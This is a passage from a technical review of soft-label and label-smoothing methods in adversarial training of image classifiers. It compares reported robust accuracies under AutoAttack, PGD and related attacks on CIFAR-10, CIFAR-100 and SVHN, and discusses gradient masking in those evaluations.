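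The temperature experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that they did:

| Teacher temperature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 94.7 |
| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 54.4 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 0.0 |

Chen and Lee point out that ordinary networks are extremely confident on CIFAR-10, so the labels at a temperature of 1 are almost one-hot. Yet this setting already achieved 1.3 of the 2.0 points gained over TRADES. Either a tiny amount of softening produces most of the gain, or the rest of the training was better than the baseline's.

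At a temperature of 15, the network had almost 100% robust accuracy during training and 0% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was typical of a network without adversarial training. The training attack had stopped causing errors, so the network no longer learned from real adversarial examples. Soft labels can therefore cause complete gradient masking even if they come from an accurate teacher and the training includes a multi-step attack.

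### Self-Guided Label Refinement

Yu and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Label Refinement (SGLR), needs no teacher network. It mixes the network's current predictions for the clean and the attacked image, adds the result to a running average of earlier predictions, and blends that average with the one-hot target. Unlike ADR, it averages the network's outputs rather than its weights.

On a ResNet-18, SGLR raised the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy from 47.7% to 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.7% to 27.5% on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, SGLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.2%, compared with 40.2% for one-hot targets. The best-checkpoint gains appeared about one and a half times as large under PGD-20, at 5.7 and 7.2 points. The CIFAR-100 baseline was also about two points lower than the baselines Dong et al. and Wu et al. measured, so the 4.8-point AutoAttack gain is probably too generous.

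The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Low Temperature Distillation used a WideResNet-34-10 and the others a ResNet-18.

| Method | Source of the soft label | Networks trained first | Best AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, fitted labels | Robust network | One | 47.4 → 49.1 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | Robust network and ordinary network | Two | 47.4 → 50.0 |
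| Low Temperature Distillation | Ordinary network | One | 53.1 → 55.1 |
| SGLR | Average of the network's past predictions | None | 47.7 → 51.2 |
| ADR | Network with averaged weights | None | 48.8 → 50.4 |

### Calibration under attack

Wu and colleagues present ADR's labels as well calibrated, based on histograms of entropy. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. Robust networks had higher entropy on images they misclassified and on CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of the classes they were trained on. Networks trained with ADR generally had even higher entropy, which shows that they were less confident but doesn't establish that they were better calibrated.

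Yu and colleagues did measure the expected calibration error for SGLR on attacked images, with mixed results:

| ECE on attacked images | One-hot, best | One-hot, last | SGLR, best | SGLR, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Square Attack | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

At the end of training, SGLR was better calibrated under both attacks. With early stopping, it was better under PGD but almost three times worse under Square Attack, probably because it was underconfident. Square Attack fools a network less often than PGD does, so confidence that suits PGD examples is too low for Square Attack examples. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their network is still not well calibrated.

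### Checks for gradient masking

AutoAttack is the main safeguard for all these methods. It cut the robust accuracy of the 2019 defences to about 37%, so it would have exposed their weakness. Dong and colleagues ran the most useful further check, a set of separate attacks on their CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 52.1% under PGD-1000, 55.2% under Square Attack and 57.7% under RayS, which uses only the predicted class. Attacks with less information lowered accuracy less, as expected. The improvement over one-hot targets was also similar under all three, between 1.4 and 2.0 points, whereas gradient masking usually inflates results most under PGD.

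Wu and colleagues confirmed that ADR's accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows, and that it hardly changes when PGD runs for more than 16 steps. They also plotted the loss around a few images and found it smooth. These checks add little to the AutoAttack evaluation, since the accuracy of Feature Scattering and similar defences had also fallen to zero under PGD with an unlimited budget.

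Yu and colleagues used transferred examples to check SGLR for gradient masking. Its accuracy was 64.0% on PGD examples made with an adversarially trained ResNet-34, compared with 56.4% under direct PGD-20, and they concluded that it does not mask gradients. But the network trained on one-hot targets had 63.9% accuracy on the same transferred examples, although its clean accuracy was about two points lower. Transferred examples are a weak attack, so the similar accuracies neither contradict nor support SGLR's gain under AutoAttack.

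Chen and Lee used only AutoAttack, which revealed the failure at high temperatures. Dong and colleagues' AutoAttack results provide an independent check on distillation with weight averaging. None of these tests used an attack designed for the method being tested, so the true robust accuracies could be somewhat lower.

### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) explains robust overfitting without assuming that any labels are wrong. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel feature helps a network separate them from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. It also raises the truck logit on pictures of cars, and a one-hot target penalises that. Early in adversarial training, when the loss is high, the feature's benefit outweighs this penalty. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by dropping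 the feature and relying on details unique to each class, which makes it less robust on new images. A soft label that gives a car some probability of being a truck removes much of the penalty.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculate how much each feature in the last layer contributes to the correct logit, average the contributions over attacked test images of each class, and compare classes $i$ and $j$ by the cosine similarity of the averages $A_i$ and $A_j$:

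$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert_2\,\lVert A_j\rVert_2}$$

A high similarity between two classes means that the network recognises both by the same features. In a CIFAR-10 run of 200 passes, the similarities grew until robust accuracy peaked at pass 108, and then the similarities fell as the network overfitted. With distillation, they barely changed between the best checkpoint and the last. The drop in similarity after the peak was larger when the training budget was larger, which matches the pattern of robust overfitting.

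This is a correlation, and the labels may directly influence the measure. A network that learns to give cars some probability of being trucks will tend to use similar features for both, whether or not that makes it more robust. The account is compatible with Dong and colleagues' account, because a network can lower its training loss by both dropping shared features and memorising labels.

### Softness or information

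If shared features explain the benefit, uniform label smoothing should help less than a teacher's labels. Uniform smoothing gives a car the same probability of being a frog as of being a truck, so a wheel feature that raises only the truck logit still increases the loss. Yu and colleagues' comparison fits this prediction. Uniform smoothing that left a probability of 0.82 on the true class raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points, while SGLR raised it by 3.5 points.

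Extra softness can't explain the gain over uniform smoothing. In an ablation, Yu and colleagues gave the network's predictions a weight of only 20%, so the labels always gave the true class a probability of at least 0.80. That probability was above 0.82 whenever the averaged prediction gave the true class more than 10%, so most of these labels were firmer than the uniform ones. Robust accuracy, apparently under PGD-20, was still 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for uniform smoothing at the end of training. Raising the weight to 80% lowered robust accuracy to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%.

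An ordinary network can also supply useful soft labels. Wu and colleagues argue that such a network is a poor guide because its outputs are overconfident and change drastically under attack, yet Chen and Lee got gains of a similar size from one. When they tried an adversarially trained teacher instead, the new network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%, which they considered unacceptable. Robust networks make more errors on clean images, and those errors pass into the labels.

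A network's predictions reflect both which wrong classes an image resembles and how hard the image is to classify. The experiments above do not separate the effects of these two kinds of information, and SGLR's averaging over time may also help by keeping the targets steady. A cleaner test would keep the probability each label assigns to the true class and shuffle the remaining probabilities among the wrong classes. If the shuffled labels worked as well, resemblances between classes, such as cars and trucks, would not matter, and a method would only need to choose how much to soften each image's label.

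## Label smoothing in multi-step adversarial training, uniform and per example

Uniform label smoothing and methods that vary the amount of smoothing by image or class all soften labels without using any information about which classes an image resembles. When training already uses a strong multi-step attack, uniform smoothing adds less than one point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Smoothing hard images more than easy ones adds between one and two points.

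### Mild uniform smoothing

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against a multi-step attack and changed one training setting at a time. They tried four levels of label smoothing and tested the networks with several strong attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and approximate true-class masses.

| Network and attack | One-hot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
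|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.5 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-1000, cross-entropy | 52.3 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-1000, margin loss | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-18, RayS | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | 52.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10, RayS | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 60.6 |

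The largest gains under AutoAttack are 0.7 and 0.8 points, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Chance alone probably doesn't explain these gains, since five training runs of TRADES in the same study had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But with a smoother activation function the gain shrank to 0.3 points on the WideResNet-34-10, and on a larger network it disappeared.

A familiar pattern also appears faintly in the ResNet-18 results with the heaviest smoothing, where accuracy is still 0.7 points above the one-hot result under cross-entropy PGD but 0.1 points below it under the margin loss. Pang and colleagues recommend mild smoothing, but they warn that it can mask gradients and needs careful testing.

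Other settings matter much more than label smoothing. Weight decay is a routine penalty on large weights, and published defences had used three different values for it. Going from the lowest value to the highest raised the WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.4% to 52.2%, a gain about seven times the best from smoothing. A researcher who compares a smoothed network with a baseline trained at a lower weight decay could easily credit smoothing with an improvement caused by the weight decay.

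On ImageNet, developers seem to carry smoothing over from ordinary training by default. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses a smoothing factor of 0.1, the value from an earlier recipe for clean images. Doubling the factor raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points on one architecture and lowered it by 0.2 on another. Both settings use smoothing, so the comparison doesn't measure how much smoothing helps over one-hot targets.

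### Heavy uniform smoothing

Naseer and colleagues trained networks with labels that gave the true class a probability of 0.5, as in Feature Scattering, but used multi-step attacks. They tested the networks with the guided attack that had broken Feature Scattering on CIFAR-100.

| Accuracy under the guided attack (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, one-hot | 44.0 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
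| Standard adversarial training, true-class mass 0.5 | 44.7 | 23.4 | 46.3 |
| TRADES, one-hot | 52.8 | 25.1 | 55.0 |
| TRADES, true-class mass 0.5 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 55.9 |

Heavy smoothing probably has little effect on robustness. Accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.9% in one comparison, which they cite as evidence that heavy smoothing can reduce robustness, but it rose slightly in the other five.

Label smoothing did not cause gradient masking in these tests. In five of the six comparisons, PGD overstated accuracy by about as much with smoothed labels as with one-hot targets, and in the sixth it did so by less. As with Mask-AT, training against a multi-step attack instead of a one-step attack removes most of the risk of masking, but not always all of it, as results on SVHN in a later study show.

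### Customized Adversarial Training

In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) gave each training image its own perturbation budget and softened its label in proportion to that budget. They argued that using a large budget for every image prevents the network from fitting images near the decision boundary. In a toy dataset whose two classes each lay 1.75 from the best boundary, training with a budget of 1 produced a good boundary, but training with a budget of 4 produced a distorted one.

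Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) works as follows:

1. Start every image with a budget of zero.
2. Each time the image comes up in training, attack it with its current budget plus 0.005, which is about 1.3/255.
3. If the network still classifies the image correctly, keep the larger budget, up to a limit of 8/255. Otherwise, go back to the smaller one.
4. Train on the attacked image with the label
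$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y_i) + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$
where $\varepsilon_i$ is the image's budget, $c$ is 10, and $u$ is a random probability distribution over the classes.

An image with a budget of zero keeps its one-hot label. At the full budget, the true-class mass averages 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

Cheng and colleagues justify the soft labels by arguing that an image on the boundary between two classes should get a 50–50 prediction. This reasoning doesn't quite fit their method. A budget stops growing when the attack starts to succeed, so every image whose budget stays below the limit ends up close to the boundary, whatever its budget. The images whose budgets reach the limit may still be far from the boundary, yet they get the softest labels.

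The reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet are very high. The second version of CAT adds the margin loss to the training loss.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3 | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| CAT, cross-entropy | 93.5 | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| CAT, cross-entropy plus margin loss | 89.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 |

Changing the attack's loss lowers the first version's accuracy by 11.5 points, a clear sign that PGD missed errors. The second version has almost no gap, but it was trained on the same loss that the attack uses, so this doesn't rule out gradient masking. Adversarial Interpolation Training had similar scores before AutoAttack roughly halved them.

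Two other results increase the doubt. Accuracy levelled off as the attacker's budget grew to more than twice the training budget, even though larger changes should keep causing more errors. On a smaller network, per-example budgets and soft labels each helped little alone but together greatly raised accuracy under PGD. The white-box tests on CIFAR-10 used only PGD with the two losses, so the 73% figure is not good evidence of robustness. An AutoAttack result would be much more informative.

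### Hard images and memorisation

CAT gives its softest labels to images that are easy for the network to classify. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the softest labels to hard images instead, because they think hard images cause much of robust overfitting. Three of the four researchers also invented AVmixup.

An image's difficulty here is how often the network misclassifies it during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change, so the network seemed to be memorising hard images without learning anything useful from them.

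An experiment that removed hard images from the training set supports this explanation. It used Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a faster attack related to AutoAttack that adjusts its random starting points and stops attacking images on which the model seems too hard to fool.

| Training images on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3 | 49.7 |
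| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7 | 53.4 |

A network trained on a fifth less data became 1.6 points more robust, though it lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

The labels of hard images contributed little to robustness. When Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones, robust accuracy at the end of training fell from 46.1% to 45.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%. Removing the same images raised robust accuracy to 48.8%.

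They also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training reached 77.6% clean accuracy, close to the 78.5% reached with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hard images reached only 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% under A³, below the 10% expected by chance, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% when trained on the easy images. The hard images come disproportionately from a few classes, but this can't fully explain the gap, since ordinary training worked well on the same images.

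In another experiment, the researchers used the 5,000 hardest images, chosen because networks kept misclassifying them. A network trained without these images got practically all of them wrong under attack, whereas one trained with them could reach 100% accuracy on them. Failure on images chosen this way was to be expected, so the experiment proves less than it seems to.

### The theory and its assumptions

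Lee and colleagues support their account with two simple models. The first is a two-class logistic classifier that classifies a hard image and an easy one correctly, at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from its boundary. Each image's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. If the distances are 1 and 4, these influences are 0.27 and 0.02. An attack that moves both images one unit closer to the boundary raises them to 0.50 and 0.05, so the difference grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The difference grows whenever the attack's budget is below $(d_1+d_2)/2$. Adversarial training therefore widens the gap in influence between hard and easy images, compared with ordinary training.

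The second model explains why that influence should be harmful. It has a true label $y$ of −1 or +1, an attack budget $\varepsilon$, and three kinds of feature:

- A robust feature averages $\eta y$, with $\eta > \varepsilon$, so the attacker can't reverse it. Only normal images have it.
- Weak features average $\beta\eta y$, with $\beta\eta < \varepsilon$, so the attacker can reverse them. All images have them.
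- A memorisation feature appears only in hard images. It averages $\eta y$ on training images but only $\beta\eta y$ on new ones.

Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and divides the weight between the robust and memorisation features in the ratio $m:n$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of normal and hard training images. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard images therefore lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images.

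Much of this conclusion is built into the model, where hard images are defined as having no feature that could help on new images under attack. The proof also requires the classifier to have a fixed bias, a constant added to every score. Without a bias, the score on a normal image is a multiple of the robust feature. Adding hard training images shrinks that multiple but never changes the score's sign, so accuracy stays the same. The model's two classes are mirror images of each other, so there is no reason to give the classifier a bias.

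### Difficulty Proportional Label Smoothing

Pruning helps only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose until about 20% of the images were gone and then declined, and the best cut-off changed with the perturbation budget. Difficulty Proportional Label Smoothing (DPLS) avoids choosing a cut-off:

1. Run adversarial training with one-hot targets for 90 epochs. Count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image.
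2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $s_i$ of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1.
3. Give each image a true-class mass of
$$m_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$
and spread the rest evenly over the wrong classes. Here $\lambda$ is the true-class mass of the hardest image.
4. Finish the last 20 epochs of training with these labels.

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ is 0.5. The easiest image keeps its one-hot target, an image of difficulty 0.5 gets a target of 0.75 for its true class, and the average true-class target is about 0.90. The new labels take effect ten epochs before the learning rate drops, which is when memorisation would otherwise begin.

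Lee and colleagues also state a theorem that the best true-class mass is proportional to the strength of an image's robust feature, but their proof doesn't establish this. The quantity it minimises is linear in each mass, so the best value is always at one end of the allowed range, 0.5 or 1. Images whose robust feature is stronger than their memorisation feature therefore get a one-hot target, and the rest get a uniform label. A uniform label has no effect on the weights in this model, so the result amounts to pruning with a perfect cut-off, and support for graded labels has to come from experiments.

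### Results under the stronger attack

The main comparison uses WideResNet-28-10 networks and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Pruning removes the hardest 10% of images, and uniform smoothing assigns the true class roughly the same average label probability as DPLS does.

| Accuracy under A³ (%) | One-hot | Pruning | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
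| CIFAR-100 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| SVHN | 35.2 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 42.0 |
| STL-10 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.1 | 29.0 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.2 | 34.9 | 34.0 | 36.1 |

DPLS is best in every row. It improves on one-hot targets by 1.1 to 2.9 points, except on SVHN with standard adversarial training, where the gain is much larger. It lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Uniform smoothing gains little or loses accuracy except in that SVHN row and on STL-10 with TRADES. On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of label are equally soft on average, so the advantage of DPLS must come from how it distributes the softness.

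The CIFAR-10 result also holds under other attacks. Under Margin Decomposition, which revealed weaknesses in the three softened-label defences from around 2019, DPLS raised accuracy from 51.9% to 54.1%. Under RayS, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 62.1%. With TRADES, the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points.

The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, every value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 beat one-hot targets, and 0.3 did slightly better than the published 0.5. Three other measures of difficulty, including one from networks without adversarial training, also worked, with accuracies between 52.7% and 53.4%.

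### How much comes from the soft labels

Softening an image's label reduces the image's influence on training, but giving its loss a smaller weight does this more directly. Lee and colleagues tried such reweighting on CIFAR-10, using the same difficulty scores and keeping the one-hot targets. Accuracy under A³ rose from 51.8% to 53.2%, compared with 54.0% for DPLS, so reweighting achieved 1.4 points of the 2.2-point gain without soft labels. With TRADES, reweighting reached 54.9% and DPLS 55.2%. Clean accuracy was also 0.7 to 1.0 points higher with DPLS than with reweighting.

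Results at smaller budgets suggest that memorisation of hard images doesn't fully explain the gain from DPLS either. The theory predicts that hard images do less harm when the budget is smaller. Pruning fits this prediction, as it gained 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255 but lost 0.3 at 2/255. The gain from DPLS shrank less, from 2.2 points to 2.1 and then 1.5. Its labels may help in some additional way, or they may just preserve useful information that pruning throws away.

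### Comparison with other remedies for robust overfitting

Lee and colleagues also compared DPLS with three methods that take soft labels from network predictions. Two of them, self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling, use running averages of the network's own predictions. The third is distillation with weight averaging.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
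| One-hot targets | 87.2 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.9 | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.8 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 88.3 | 57.9 | 53.5 |
| DPLS | 86.2 | 58.1 | 54.0 |
| DPLS with weight averaging | 87.1 | 60.1 | 55.9 |

DPLS has the best A³ result of the methods used alone, but it leads distillation by only half a point and its clean accuracy is two points lower. Temporal ensembling is slightly ahead of DPLS under PGD but more than a point behind under A³. The table doesn't include weight averaging with one-hot targets, so it doesn't show how much of the large gain in the last row comes from weight averaging. In tests by Wu and colleagues, weight averaging with one-hot targets gained 1.9 points on a similar network.

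DPLS bases its soft labels only on difficulty and spreads the remaining probability evenly, yet it does at least as well under A³ as methods whose labels also reflect which classes an image resembles. This suggests that much of those methods' benefit comes from accounting for difficulty, although they differ from DPLS in other ways too.

When Lee and colleagues added DPLS to stronger training methods, it helped less. Accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.1% with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, and from 57.3% to 57.8% with a method that trains on a million extra generated images.

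### Inflated PGD scores on SVHN

On SVHN, the choice of attack changes the size of the improvement dramatically.

| Accuracy on SVHN (%) | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets | 52.9 | 35.2 |
| Uniform smoothing, true-class mass 0.9 | 66.2 | 38.4 |
| DPLS | 76.5 | 42.0 |
| TRADES, one-hot targets | 59.1 | 47.5 |
| TRADES with DPLS | 59.4 | 49.1 |

With standard adversarial training, DPLS appears to gain almost 24 points under PGD, but the gain shrinks to 6.8 points under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like gradient masking. To reduce the effect, they used the soft labels only in the outer training loss, not in the attack. They attribute the remaining effect to a peculiarity of SVHN, since they saw no masking on the other datasets or with TRADES.

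Soft labels can't be the only cause, because PGD already overstated the one-hot network's accuracy by 17.7 points. But they made the problem much worse, raising the overstatement to 34.5 points with DPLS. The SVHN labels were also more extreme than those for CIFAR-10, because the hardest images had uniform labels. TRADES may have avoided the problem because its attack and robustness term don't use labels, so Lee and colleagues softened only the labels in its loss on clean images.

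The remaining gain of 6.8 points may also be partly due to a weak baseline. The one-hot network of Naseer and colleagues had 46.0% accuracy on SVHN under their guided attack, higher than the 42.0% for DPLS under A³. The attacks and training details differ, so the comparison is only approximate. Margin Decomposition and RayS would be useful checks, but the published results for those attacks cover only CIFAR-10.

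### Smoothing by class

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 46.4% under AutoAttack but only 16.8% on the worst class. An attacker who can choose which images to alter would concentrate on that class.

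They first varied ordinary label smoothing by class. One network was trained on labels with a true-class mass of 0.80 for every class, and another on labels with 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. With the class-specific labels, accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average stayed at about 52%.

The full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), trains a student network on the predictions of a robust teacher and gives each class its own temperature. After each epoch, it lowers the temperature for classes where the student's loss is above average, to sharpen their labels, and raises it for the others. It does this separately for clean and attacked images. The closest comparison is RSLAD, the distillation method that ABSLD extends, which doesn't adjust temperatures by class.

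| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | PGD, average | PGD, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.3 | 21.0 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| RSLAD | 54.0 | 28.5 | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| ABSLD | 54.5 | 36.5 | 50.3 | 31.0 |

ABSLD makes the worst class considerably more robust under both PGD and AutoAttack. Compared with RSLAD, its average accuracy is half a point higher under PGD but a point lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the average also rose under PGD, from 31.2% to 32.4%, and fell under AutoAttack, from 26.5% to 25.4%. Accuracy on the worst tenth of classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6% under AutoAttack.

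Zhao and colleagues also prove that firmer labels for hard classes narrow the gap in error between hard and easy classes, but they measure error by cross-entropy against the one-hot label. A network that exactly fits a label with 0.95 on the true class has a cross-entropy of 0.05, and one that fits a label with 0.65 has 0.43, even if both classify every image correctly. The gap can therefore narrow without any change in accuracy, so the AutoAttack results are much better evidence than the theorem.

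ABSLD gives firmer labels to hard classes. DPLS seems to contradict this, because it gives softer labels to hard images, which are concentrated in those classes. Yet DPLS also helped the hard classes. With standard adversarial training, it raised accuracy under A³ from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the other five. The two methods probably work differently. ABSLD's firm labels for birds and soft labels for aeroplanes encourage a network to call an ambiguous image a bird, which helps one class at the expense of the other. DPLS leaves typical birds with firm labels and mainly stops the network from memorising unusual ones.

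Class balance may still matter when a method treats images individually. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, pruning the hardest tenth of all images raised accuracy under A³ from 54.1% to 54.6%, but pruning the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.2%. Most of the small gain therefore came from removing more images from hard classes than from easy ones.
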